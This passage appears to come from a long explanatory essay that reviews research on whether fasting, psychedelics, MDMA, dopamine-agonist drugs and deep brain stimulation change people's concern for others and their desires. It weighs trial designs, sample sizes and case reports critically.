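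Laboratory experiments support a link between pain and giving, at least for a person's own contributions. *The Martyrdom Effect* describes five experiments. In one, people donated more to a charity when they expected to suffer while raising money for it than when they expected the fundraising to be easy. In another, people contributed more real money to a common fund when contributing meant actual pain. They did not simply enjoy suffering, since most people who could choose between the two kinds of fundraising event preferred the easy one. But in each case the pain was for the cause, as Weil's hunger was meant to be, unlike the pain of a hermit who whips himself in private for his own sins.

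### Fasting judges

Earlier research suggested that hungry or tired judges are harsher. In *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) used Ramadan, the month in which Muslims go without food and drink from dawn to sunset, to look for this effect in about half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges.

Courts in both countries assign cases to judges at random, within workload limits, so Muslim and non-Muslim judges should get similar defendants. The length of the fast also varies for reasons unrelated to the cases. Ramadan moves through the seasons from year to year, and on the same day the fast can be up to two hours longer in one district than in another. If fasting affects judges' decisions, Muslim judges should decide differently when the fast is longer, and other judges should not.

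Researchers found that Muslim judges were about 10% more likely to acquit for each extra hour of fasting, which meant about seven more acquittals per 100 cases in India and about four in Pakistan. Non-Muslim judges showed no such change. The extra acquittals did not lead to more reoffending, and higher courts were less likely to reverse the decisions. The judges did not become harsher towards non-Muslim defendants, so the leniency was not reserved for other Muslims.

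When Mehmood and colleagues traced the effect through the months before and after Ramadan, the estimates were less precise and no longer statistically significant. They know how long the prescribed fast was, but not whether each judge kept it. The study also doesn't establish the mechanism. Hunger may have improved the judges' concentration, or the religious meaning of the month may have made them more merciful.

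Leniency towards a defendant is also only a rough sign of concern for others, because a judge who acquits a guilty man is not being kind to his victim. The lower reversal rate is some evidence that the judges made better decisions as well as more lenient ones, but the judges themselves seemed less sure. In *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), Mehmood recalls that the Pakistani judges he spoke to agreed that during Ramadan "we are too lenient".

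### How harsh, how long and in whose company

The hardships in these cases differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

| Hardship | How harsh | How long | In whose company | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadan fast | No food or drink in daylight | One month | The whole community | Muslim judges acquitted more often |
| *Kavadi* | Severe pain | About a day | Family and a crowd | Larger donations, also from spectators |
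| Minnesota experiment | Loss of a quarter of body weight | Six months | The other volunteers | Withdrawal and talk about oneself |
| Gonzaga's austerities | Strict and self-imposed | From childhood to death | A religious order, away from family | Nursing of the sick, coldness to his mother |

The Minnesota men lived together and shared a cause but still withdrew from one another, so company alone does not protect people from the effects of hunger. Severity alone does not make people selfish either, since the *kavadi* is extremely painful but does not have that effect. Severe deprivation seems to do most harm when it lasts long enough to use up the body's reserves. Solitary ascetics are the hardest to judge, because no researcher has compared what hermits give or do for others before and after they withdraw. Hermits also have fewer people around who might need their help or notice if they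 had become less caring.

The Ramadan fast has safeguards that a lone ascetic has to supply for himself. It ends every evening with a meal, and the Quran excuses people who are ill or travelling. Before the festival that closes the month, Muslims who can afford it give food or money so that the poor can celebrate too. So people who fast are hungry for only part of each day and are also taught to think of the poor. In Chen and Jordan's experiment, mindfulness made students more generous only when it came with ethical teaching, and hunger may also need such teaching to have that effect.

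## Do psychedelics increase concern for others or amplify what is already there?

Psychedelics are drugs, such as LSD and psilocybin (from certain mushrooms), that briefly alter perception, mood and the sense of self. Many researchers now think their effects depend on the company and teaching that go with them, as seems to be true of hunger. Volunteers who take psilocybin in a clinic, with a sympathetic guide beside them, often say months later that they care more about other people, and their friends notice a small improvement too. But neo-Nazis have taken psychedelics and kept their politics, and so have members of a Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. There is fairly good evidence that these drugs increase empathy for a few hours. The evidence for a lasting increase in concern is weaker, and political attitudes don't seem to shift in a consistent direction.

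### How psilocybin and LSD act

The body turns psilocybin into psilocin, which, like LSD, activates the 5-HT2A receptor for the chemical messenger serotonin. Giving volunteers a drug that blocks this receptor beforehand prevents most of the psychedelic effects. A psilocybin session lasts about six hours, and an LSD session often lasts ten or more.

In 2019, the neuroscientists Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston proposed an explanation of how a single session could change someone's outlook:

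1. The brain constantly predicts what the senses will report, and revises its beliefs when a prediction fails.
2. The firmer a belief is, the less it changes. People's broad beliefs about themselves and the world are normally so firm that one surprising experience hardly affects them.
3. Psychedelics loosen these broad beliefs, so new experiences can change them more.
4. As the drug wears off, the beliefs become firm again, possibly in a different form.

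Suppose a man has believed for years that his brother despises him. During a session he remembers his brother driving all night to visit him in hospital, and the memory affects him more than it usually would. But a remark from his guide that some relatives are best avoided would also affect him more. So the hypothesis explains why people might change, but gives no reason to expect them to become kinder.

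Evidence from brain recordings is indirect. The Microdose's *Psilocybin changes people's brains after their first trip* describes a 2026 study, led by Carhart-Harris, in which 28 people who had never tried a psychedelic took 25 mg of psilocybin. Their brain signals became more varied and less predictable during the session, and those whose signals changed most in this way reported greater wellbeing a month later. A neuroscientist outside the study cautioned that the sample was small. Less predictable brain signals also don't by themselves show that a person's beliefs have loosened.

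Carhart-Harris and other colleagues tested suggestibility more directly in 2015. They gave ten healthy volunteers LSD on one day and a placebo on another, and each time asked them to imagine things such as an outstretched arm growing heavy. The volunteers responded more strongly to these suggestions on LSD. The experiment was very small, and imagining a heavy arm is very different from adopting someone else's morals, but the result supports the idea that people on psychedelics are unusually open to influence.

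### Trials that found more concern

The best-known evidence comes from Roland Griffiths and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, who questioned volunteers and also asked their friends and relatives about them. The table compares two of their trials with a Swiss experiment by Pokorny and colleagues and a recent trial at King's College London.

| Trial | Psilocybin dose | People | Blinding | Last follow-up |
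|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, 2006 | 30 mg per 70 kg of body weight | 36 | Double-blind, compared with a stimulant | 2 months, with a later report at 14 months |
| Johns Hopkins, 2018 | 20 mg, then 30 mg, per 70 kg | 75 | Double-blind for dose, compared with two doses of 1 mg | 6 months |
| Pokorny and colleagues, 2017 | About 15 mg per 70 kg | 32 | Double-blind, compared with a placebo | Same day |
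| King's College London, 2026 | 10 mg or 25 mg | 89 | Double-blind, compared with a placebo | 85 days |

In the 2006 trial, volunteers took psilocybin in one session and methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, in another. Two months after taking psilocybin, they reported better attitudes and behaviour, including more altruism, and attributed the changes to the session. The researchers also telephoned three people whom each volunteer had named as knowing them well, before and after the sessions, and asked them to rate the volunteer on qualities such as patience, caring and compassion. These ratings rose slightly after psilocybin.

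Ratings by other people are much better evidence than volunteers' opinions of themselves, since Martin's retired doctor showed how badly a person can misjudge his own state. But the volunteers chose the observers, and may well have told them how good the experience was. The ratings also covered humour, optimism and self-confidence, so a volunteer who had only become more cheerful would have scored higher.

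The 2018 trial combined psilocybin with encouragement to meditate, keep a diary and take up other spiritual practices. Six months later, the high-dose groups reported more forgiveness, gratitude and closeness to others than the 1 mg group, and observers also rated them more favourably. People changed more if they had a stronger mystical experience and if they practised more. Since everyone received some encouragement to practise, the trial doesn't show what psilocybin would do for someone who did no spiritual practice.

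Smigielski and colleagues tested a similar combination in 2019 with 39 experienced meditators on a five-day retreat, giving some of them psilocybin and others a placebo. After four months, the psilocybin group reported larger improvements in their emotional and social lives, and people who knew them agreed. This suggests the drug can add something to meditation even in people who have practised for years. But none of these trials measured whether participants were more willing to give up money, time or a seat for someone else.

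Pokorny's group measured empathy while psilocybin was still working. Volunteers looked at photographs of people in emotional situations, said what each person was feeling, and rated how much they felt for them. The drug increased how much they felt but not how accurately they identified the emotions. It also didn't change their answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In experiments by Dolder and colleagues, LSD had a similar effect on empathy and made people more generous in hypothetical choices about dividing money. But it made them worse at recognising sad and fearful faces, which may limit how much their warmth helps people in distress.

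The King's College London trial is the most direct evidence about values. *Can a psychedelic journey change what you value most?* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the 10 mg and 25 mg doses both increased volunteers' concern for others, self-acceptance and appreciation of life, and that these changes were still present after 12 weeks. The 10 mg group also cared less about worldly achievements such as wealth. The 25 mg group became more concerned about social and planetary issues, but this had faded by the last follow-up.

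Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured values. Their questionnaire, designed for people who had nearly died, asked volunteers to estimate how much they had changed since the session. Standard personality questionnaires, which the volunteers filled in at different times, showed no change. People who believe they have been through something profound may remember their former selves as more selfish than they were.

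### Why losing the self might change values

*Psychedelic unselfing* (Kähönen, 2023) offers a philosophical explanation of such changes. The term "unselfing" comes from the British novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who describes brooding over an injury to her prestige, then seeing a kestrel hovering outside the window. For a moment she notices only the kestrel, and when she returns to her grievance it seems less important.

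On Kähönen's account, the sense of self makes whatever affects a person's own body, plans and reputation stand out, which is useful but can crowd out everything else. Psychedelics often weaken the sense of self for a few hours, so the person can pay attention to things for their own sake and notice that they matter. He thinks this explains why most reported changes are towards "self-transcendent" values, those concerned with something beyond a person's own gains and losses. He therefore thinks psychedelics might help people improve morally.

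The King's College London results fit this account. Volunteers who felt the strongest sense of unity and euphoria, which researchers call oceanic boundlessness, reported the largest changes in their values. However, the researchers did not assign that feeling at random, and people inclined to have such experiences may also be inclined to report such changes.

Kähönen's definition of self-transcendent values is also broad enough to include art, nature and spirituality. His opening example is a businessman who thanked Albert Hofmann, the chemist who discovered LSD, for giving his life a new direction. The man had been a thorough materialist until LSD awakened his interest in art, literature, philosophy and religion. Kähönen doesn't report that he became kinder to his employees. People who lose interest in themselves can become absorbed in paintings as easily as in other people. Kähönen accepts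 that only some psychedelic experiences change values in this way, and that surroundings can affect whether any change lasts.

### MDMA works differently

MDMA, or ecstasy, mainly makes nerve cells release stored serotonin and noradrenaline, both chemical messengers, and it raises levels of the hormone oxytocin. It rarely causes the visions or loss of self that psilocybin does. People who take it usually feel warm, talkative and close to whoever is with them.

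In 2014, Hysek and colleagues gave 32 healthy volunteers 125 mg of MDMA on one day and a placebo on another, without telling them or the staff which they were getting. On MDMA, volunteers felt more for people in photographs but were no better at identifying what those people were feeling. Men also divided money more generously. Both sexes, especially women, were worse at recognising fear, anger and sadness in faces.

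How generous someone is on MDMA seems to depend on who will benefit. In an experiment by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 32 people who had used the drug before chose between money for themselves and money for somebody else. A dose of 1 mg per kg of body weight made them more generous to a close friend but not to a stranger, though half that dose slightly increased generosity to strangers. Gabay and colleagues had 20 men play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or cheat. On MDMA, the men cooperated more with partners who had proved trustworthy, but not with those who had cheated them. So the drug may strengthen good relationships more than it extends concern to new people, which is roughly what the amplifier view predicts.

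There is at least one case of wider change. The journalist Rachel Nuwer describes Brendan, a former regional leader of an American white nationalist group, who volunteered for an MDMA experiment on the pleasure of being touched. During the session he came to believe that his politics were wrong and that love mattered most. He later sought help to change his views, though he said that racist thoughts still came to him. But activists had recently exposed him and he had lost his job, so he already had strong reasons to reconsider. The drug may have helped him do so, but it might not have produced the same change in someone who was comfortable with his politics.

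### Set and setting

The psychologist Timothy Leary and his colleagues popularised the phrase "set and setting" in the 1960s. Set is a person's state of mind, including mood, hopes and expectations, and setting is the physical and social surroundings, such as the room, the music and the other people there.

In 1959, the anthropologist Anthony Wallace compared the effects of mescaline, a psychedelic, on white volunteers in experiments and on Native Americans who took peyote, a cactus that contains it, in religious ceremonies. The white volunteers had sharp swings of mood and sometimes dropped their usual manners. The Native Americans were typically reverent and behaved properly throughout. The two groups differed in many ways besides setting, but the comparison makes it implausible that the drug alone determines how people behave.

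Later research on people who take psychedelics on their own initiative points the same way. *From Egoism to Ecoism* (Kettner, Gandy and colleagues, 2019) found that people felt more connected to nature after a psychedelic experience, especially if they thought natural surroundings had influenced it. *Transformative experience and social connectedness mediate the mood-enhancing effects of psychedelic use* (Forstmann, Yudkin and colleagues, 2020), a large field study at festivals, found that people who had recently taken psychedelics were in a better mood, apparently because they had had a transformative experience and felt more connected to others. Festivals are full of friendly strangers, though, and feeling connected to them doesn't necessarily mean wanting to look after them.

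In clinical trials, patients usually take psychedelics in a comfortable room with carefully chosen music and attentive therapists, who often hope that the patients will become more open and loving. The trials therefore show, at best, what psychedelics do in the company of such therapists.

### Psychedelics among the authoritarian and the violent

Since the 1960s, many people have associated psychedelics with peace and left-wing politics. MIND Foundation's *Psychedelics* describes a 1969 protester's sign that read "Drop acid, not bombs" and a sign from the 2020 marches after the murder of George Floyd that said police officers needed to take ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon.

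Pace and Devenot (2021) argue in *Right-Wing Psychedelia* that any experience that challenges someone's worldview can shift their politics in any direction. They call psychedelics "politically pluripotent", meaning that they can support many kinds of politics depending on set and setting, and reject the idea that the drugs themselves push people leftwards. Their cases include members of several neo-Nazi organisations. They also argue that believers in hierarchy can easily fit the feeling that everything is connected into their beliefs. Someone who feels at one with the universe may conclude that all people are equal, or that everyone has a natural place in an order with his own people at the top.

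Diego Durán, a sixteenth-century Spanish friar, wrote that guests at the coronation of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma II ate mushrooms after the sacrifice of human captives. He was writing decades later and disapproved of Aztec religion, so the details are uncertain. But other Spanish writers also described mushrooms at Aztec feasts, and the Aztecs practised human sacrifice.

Aum Shinrikyo is a disturbing modern case. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, attracted followers in 1980s Japan with yoga, Buddhism and prophecies of the end of the world. His followers meditated, fasted and gave up their possessions. Asahara taught that killing people could benefit them by saving them from bad karma. In 1994 the group began making LSD and giving it to followers in initiation rituals. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

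LSD can't have started the violence, because members of Aum had already murdered a lawyer who was campaigning against the group, along with his wife and baby son, in 1989. But followers could easily take their visions as proof of Asahara's powers, and he was teaching unusually suggestible people that murder was a kindness. Like Sogyal's students, they had learned to explain away their doubts. The drug may have strengthened their loyalty, but so may the fasting, isolation and threats, and nobody can separate these influences now.

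Cases like these refute the claim that psychedelics always make people gentler. They can't show how often the drugs make people worse, because there is no complete record of neo-Nazis who took LSD and then left the movement.

### Do psychedelics make people less authoritarian?

Surveys seemed to support the association with left-wing politics. In a 2017 internet survey of 893 people by Nour and colleagues, those who had used psychedelics more often were more liberal, more open to new experiences and less authoritarian. The researchers found no such pattern for cocaine, which suggests that it does not hold for all illegal drug users. But liberal people may be more willing to try psychedelics, and Nour warned PsyPost against reading the results as proof that the drugs had changed anyone.

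Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018), in *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin*, measured people before and after treatment instead. They gave seven patients whose depression other treatments had not relieved 10 mg of psilocybin and, a week later, 25 mg. Seven healthy people of similar ages received no treatment. The patients knew what they were taking. A week after the second dose, they scored lower on authoritarianism than before treatment, while the untreated group had not changed. After 7 to 12 months, the patients' scores were still lower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

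The study had only seven patients, and its result depended on a lenient one-sided test, which counts only a change in the expected direction. That test gave a *p*-value of 0.039. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.08, which is not conventionally significant. Comparing patients with healthy people was also a problem, because recovering from depression can change someone's answers to many questions, whatever caused the recovery.

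Lyons and Carhart-Harris later joined a team that looked for the effect again in three larger samples. In *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate five statements, such as "Schools should teach children to obey authority", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

People in the first sample were already planning to take a psychedelic, mostly LSD, psilocybin or ayahuasca. Of the 629 who answered beforehand, 269 answered again two weeks after taking it and 180 after four weeks. Only 9% of those who answered at two weeks had never taken a psychedelic before.

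The second sample was 28 healthy people who had never taken a psychedelic. They received 1 mg of psilocybin, too little to notice, and four weeks later 25 mg. The researchers told them only that each dose could be anything up to 25 mg. These were apparently the same 28 people whose brain signals became less predictable.

The third sample was 59 patients with moderate to severe depression, whom the researchers randomly assigned to two groups. One group received two 25 mg doses of psilocybin three weeks apart and daily placebo capsules for six weeks. The other received two 1 mg doses of psilocybin and daily escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Both groups had psychological support.

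| Sample | Average before | Average afterwards | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using psychedelics on their own initiative | 1.87 | 1.79 | 4 weeks after use |
| Healthy first-time users | 2.09 | 1.96 | 4 weeks after 25 mg |
| Patients given psilocybin | 2.24 | 2.21 | 6 weeks after the start |
| Patients given escitalopram | 2.18 | 2.12 | 6 weeks after the start |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and patients on the ordinary antidepressant changed as much as those on psilocybin. The results for people using psychedelics on their own initiative rule out a large average change among those who kept answering. The results for first-time users are less conclusive, and a moderate reduction is still possible. Two weeks after the 25 mg dose, the plausible range ran from a rise of 0.09 points to a fall of 0.43 points (about two-thirds of a standard deviation).

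Simonsson and colleagues also point out that their participants' scores had little room to fall, because they started low, and lower than those of the patients in the 2018 pilot. Simonsson told Dolan (2026), in *New research challenges the idea that psychedelics reduce authoritarian attitudes*, that the evidence for a consistent shift in either direction is "not compelling".

These figures also allow a rough test of the amplifier view, which predicts that the spread of scores should widen even if the average stays the same. The standard deviation barely changed among people using psychedelics on their own initiative (0.61 to 0.60) and first-time users (0.58 to 0.62), and it fell among patients on psilocybin (0.86 to 0.76). So there is no sign that the drugs amplified these attitudes. The test is weak, though, because few participants were authoritarian in the first place and people near the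 bottom of a scale can't move much further down.

### Tripping on the Fourth of July

Simonsson's group suggested that psychedelics might amplify the political mood around a person, but had collected no data on that mood. A 2026 American survey came closer to testing the idea by looking at the date people took the drug.

According to HealingMaps' *Can Psychedelics Shift Political Beliefs?*, researchers surveyed 21,990 adults and reached 12,345 of them again two months later. Of these, 505 had used a psychedelic in the meantime. The researchers asked about support for partisan violence, meaning how willing people were to harm political opponents or see them as legitimate targets. They also asked when people had their most intense psychedelic experience.

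DB Recovery Resources' *Psychedelics shift political attitudes* reports that people whose most intense psychedelic experience fell on the Fourth of July became less supportive of partisan violence than people who used psychedelics on other dates. It reports the opposite pattern for people who took them during the 2024 party conventions or close to Election Day, and attributes the study to Sweden's Karolinska Institutet and others. The researchers suggest that a shared holiday may have encouraged connection and belonging. Conventions, where each party spends days attacking the other, could similarly have encouraged hostility.

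This is the most direct evidence that psychedelics amplify the surrounding mood, but it is far from conclusive. *Tripping during a political convention was linked to more support for political violence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the convention result came from exploratory analyses, and researchers who examine many dates will probably find some striking patterns by chance. The Fourth of July group was also small. If 505 intense experiences were spread evenly over two months, only about eight would fall on any one day. A holiday would probably attract more, but a few unusual people could still change the result.

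People also choose when to take drugs. Someone who takes LSD on a national holiday may be at a barbecue with old friends, while someone who takes it during a party convention may be alone at home, following the news. These people could differ in ways that affect how their attitudes change, with or without the drug. The survey also doesn't clearly isolate the effect of national mood, since the barbecue may matter more than the date. Nearly half of the original participants did not answer the second time, and those who became most hostile may have been more or less likely to drop out.

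### Strengthening beliefs or loosening them

The amplifier view holds that psychedelics strengthen both a person's existing values and the influence of their surroundings. These two effects can conflict. A gentle man who took psychedelics after joining a violent group would become gentler if the drugs strengthened his values, but more violent if they strengthened the group's influence.

Research on beliefs about the nature of reality fits the second idea better. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues surveyed people before and after a psychedelic ceremony. Of 866 respondents, about 120 provided the main comparison over time. On average they moved away from materialism, the view that everything is physical. The effect size was 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months, and it was larger in first-time users.

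Most committed materialists abandoned that position after taking psychedelics, which they would not have done if the drugs simply strengthened existing beliefs. More than a third of committed dualists, who think that mind and matter are separate, moved to a less definite view. Many people who had been undecided about panpsychism, the idea that mind is present in everything, came to believe it.

The group seems to have influenced how much people's beliefs changed. Participants whose beliefs changed most tended to have felt emotionally in tune with the rest of the group during the ceremony, though this link depended on how strongly they were inclined to conform to their peers. The researchers did not assign people to more or less harmonious groups, so they can't be sure that harmony caused the change. But people who attend psychedelic ceremonies often believe in unseen realms, so it is not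 surprising that newcomers moved toward that belief.

The same researchers found a shift of similar size away from materialism (0.45 after six weeks) in the trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram, but only in the psilocybin group. This appears to be the trial in which authoritarian attitudes did not change, so the sessions may have altered patients' beliefs about the universe but not their views on obedience. Perhaps the setting encouraged spiritual reflection and nobody mentioned politics, or the patients held their political attitudes more firmly or had less room to change them.

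Participants in the ceremonies also became more fatalistic, believing more strongly that events are bound to happen as they do. The change had faded after six months, except in first-time users. Some of Martin's interviewees came to hold a similar view. Such a view might make it easier to forgive someone who caused a car accident, but it could also make campaigning for a safer road seem pointless.

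The effect of psychedelics on concern for others depends largely on whether a person ends up following his own values or those of the people around him. Guiding a cruel person is safer if he is open to influence, while a kind person is safer left alone. We can't tell from the available studies which values people end up following, because most volunteers already like the values that the guides would want to pass on.

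### What the trials can't rule out

Double-blind trials work only if participants can't tell what they have taken. Most people notice 25 mg of psilocybin, so those who get an inactive placebo soon realise it. Researchers call this functional unblinding. Suppose that merely believing one has had a life-changing experience raises self-rated compassion by 0.4 standard deviations. If everyone guessed correctly what they had taken, a trial would then show this effect even if the drug did nothing else.

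Griffiths's use of methylphenidate in 2006 and the tiny doses in later trials make it harder for participants to guess what they received, but can't prevent it entirely. Someone told to expect between 1 mg and 25 mg will still have a good idea after six uneventful hours that her dose was low. Petrova reports that the King's College London researchers recommend active placebos for future trials, since theirs was inactive.

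Many people have heard that psychedelics dissolve the ego and fill the user with love, so expectations are particularly strong. But unblinding can't easily explain Simonsson's results, because participants who expected to become less authoritarian should have reported a fall, and on average participants reported almost none. Null results are therefore more convincing here than positive ones, although the low starting scores left little room for a fall, which weakens this evidence.

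The volunteers are also unusual. Those in the 2006 Johns Hopkins trial all took part in religious or spiritual activities, at least occasionally. Many of the King's College London volunteers had taken psychedelics before, and on average they were more open to experience than the general public. Clinical trials also usually exclude people with a personal or family history of psychosis, partly because the drugs may harm them, and callous people rarely volunteer to spend a day exploring their feelings with a therapist. The trials therefore leave out the people whom the amplifier view predicts would become worse.

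Another reason for caution is that a drug experience may not change how people later treat others. Volunteers in Pokorny's experiment felt more for strangers in photographs while the drug was working, but nobody tested whether they still did a week later. The King's College London volunteers said after 12 weeks that their values had changed, but the researchers didn't check whether they behaved differently. Someone who comes home convinced that everyone is one may still neglect her family. Her relatives would be better judges of whether she had changed, especially if they didn't know she had taken psilocybin.

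## How do medicines and brain stimulation change what people want?

Many people who volunteer for a psychedelic trial hope it will change them. Patients who take a drug for Parkinson's disease or depression usually want to walk more easily or feel less miserable, and any change in their other desires surprises them. Some develop new desires, such as an urge to gamble. Others say that everything matters less to them. We know much less about what happens to their concern for others, because researchers have rarely measured it.

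### How a drug can create a desire

Dopamine makes rewards, and anything that signals them, attractive. This is the "wanting" that Robinson and Berridge distinguish from liking. Dopamine also helps people learn what is worth wanting. On the standard account, dopamine cells fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse, and the brain uses this signal to correct its expectations. In its simplest form, the rule is:

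new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose a slot machine costs £1 a play and pays out £9 one time in ten. On average, a player gains £8 on one play in ten and loses £1 on each of the others, a loss of 10p a play. If she learns by this rule, her estimate of the machine's value settles at around −10p, and she has no reason to keep playing.

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine cells, and drugs called dopamine agonists compensate by acting directly on dopamine's receptors. They act all day, whatever happens to the patient, so they may fill in the dip in dopamine that normally follows a loss. If each disappointment now lowers the player's estimate by only half as much as before, the estimate settles at around +64p, so she expects to gain from the machine even though it hasn't changed.

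The numbers are invented, and real gamblers don't just calculate averages, but an experiment Michael Frank and colleagues published in 2004 supports the general idea. Parkinson's patients learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones when on their medication, and better from bad ones when off it.

The risk of impulsive or compulsive behaviour depends on the drug. Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Dopaminergic Medication on Impulse Control and Compulsive Behaviour*, report that the riskiest dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, act mainly on the D2 and D3 types of dopamine receptor. D3 receptors are concentrated in parts of the brain involved in reward. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, is generally safer. In several experiments, the drugs also caused impulsive or compulsive behaviour in healthy animals, so the effect doesn't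 seem to require a damaged brain.

### Gambling, sex, shopping and food

In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the best-known survey of these compulsions, which covered 3,090 Parkinson's patients in routine care. According to HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease*, 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist had at least one of four compulsions, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. MDedge, a medical news site, reported figures for each compulsion from an earlier conference version of the results.

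| Compulsion | On a dopamine agonist | Not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The gambling figures are probably too low, because the published paper found compulsive gambling in 5.0% of all patients. The survey didn't assign patients to drugs at random, and doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these compulsions. But the link with agonists remained after the researchers adjusted for age and other differences. Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes pramipexole, paid for part of the study but had no obvious interest in finding that such drugs do harm.

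Later studies also find that compulsions are more common among Parkinson's patients who take dopamine agonists, but they differ on how much more common. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found compulsions in 15.4% of patients on agonists in Luxembourg and 6.9% of the others, almost the same as Weintraub. The figures are much higher when researchers follow patients for years, as in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018). By the fifth year, 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist had experienced a compulsion, compared with 12.4% of those who had never taken one, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson’s patients taking dopamine agonists*. A one-time survey misses people who have recovered and people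 whose compulsions haven't started yet.

Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, reviewed 349 studies and found that most prevalence estimates for these behaviors fell between 15% and 35%. The estimates ranged from about 6% in some East Asian groups to more than 50% elsewhere, partly because researchers used different definitions and questionnaires.

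Parkinson's disease itself changes people, so patients who take these drugs for other reasons are a useful check on whether the drugs cause compulsions. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders in patients* with pituitary tumours pooled such studies in 2026 and found that the odds of a compulsion were 2.4 times as high in patients on agonists. The increase was clear for sexual compulsions but could have been due to chance for gambling and shopping. The overall result makes it more likely that the drugs are responsible.

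Men taking an agonist are more likely to develop gambling or sexual compulsions, while women seem more likely to shop or eat compulsively. In Weintraub's survey, compulsions were more common among people with a family history of gambling problems and among those living in the United States. This partly supports the amplifier view. An agonist seems to strengthen desires that a person is already prone to and that their surroundings make easy to satisfy, so the same drug can lead one person to gamble and another to binge eat.

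### What happens when patients stop

Corvol reports that the compulsions gradually went away after patients stopped taking the agonist. In a trial that Wolfschlag's group describes, replacing the agonist with levodopa for 12 weeks made patients less impulsive on average, though several became more impulsive. So the drug seems to sustain these desires as well as start them.

However, some patients who stop have withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety, panic, depression and a craving for the drug, as *Rasagiline Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease* describes. According to *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists*, doctors had to put some of them back on the drug. These patients may have to choose between living with an unwanted compulsion and going through unbearable withdrawal.

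Their families often suffer too. Relatives in the studies that Wolfschlag's group reviewed described anger, shame, lost intimacy and debt, and most had received no warning that the drug could do this. In a Swiss study, relatives reported excessive sexual behaviour in 55% of patients, but only 17% of patients reported it themselves. The patients may have been ashamed of the behaviour or seen nothing wrong with it.

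This is evidence that the drugs can lead patients to harm people close to them, but not that the patients stop caring about those people. A man who gambles away his family's savings may still love his wife and hate what he is doing to her. Giving more money away also wouldn't prove that a patient cares more about others. In 2010, Sean O'Sullivan and colleagues described a few Parkinson's patients who had become recklessly generous on dopamine drugs. Their giving looked like another compulsion, though an experimenter who saw only the donations might have mistaken it for kindness.

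### A new taste in music

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons put electrodes in the brain and connect them to a stimulator in the chest. Doctors can change the current or switch it off, so they can compare the same person with and without stimulation.

Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe "Mr. B.", a 59-year-old man who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a small brain region central to reward. Within six months, his score on the standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

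Mr. B. had never cared much about music, though he had liked the Rolling Stones for decades. About half a year after his brain stimulator was implanted, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years, walking up and down the room and feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever his stimulator ran down, he ignored Cash without realising it and went back to his old favourites.

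That return suggests that the current was sustaining his new taste. Mantione and colleagues also consider the possibility that it did so indirectly, by making him confident enough to enjoy imagining himself as a hero. Another patient, who had stimulation in the same region for compulsive cleaning, also stopped smoking and lost weight, though *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* cautions that the stimulation may not have been the direct cause. The surgeons were trying to treat compulsions, not to change either patient's other tastes or habits.

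### Which self should decide?

Mr. B. liked his new self, and his new taste did no obvious harm. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutchman with Parkinson's disease who had a much harder choice. Three years after his operation, the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grand ideas about himself, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement returned, but he moved so badly that he could not leave his bed. They could not find a setting that avoided both problems.

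He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent, and he chose the ward. They then had him legally committed, as he wished.

There are good reasons to trust a patient's judgment when the stimulation is off. The man understood his options then, and a manic person will probably approve of being manic. In 2006, *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* described two patients who had become mildly manic without knowing it. Their families complained, though the patients themselves did not. In their cases, doctors removed the mania by adjusting the stimulator's settings, without making movement worse.

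But the unstimulated self isn't neutral either. The Dutchman made his choice while bedridden, and his condition may have made him willing to accept almost anything. People may also lack the experience to judge a desire they haven't yet had. Before his operation, Mr. B. might have found listening only to Johnny Cash absurd, but that would not have been a good reason to switch off his stimulator.

The later self has the advantage of living with the result, but the treatment that changed its desires may also have produced its approval.

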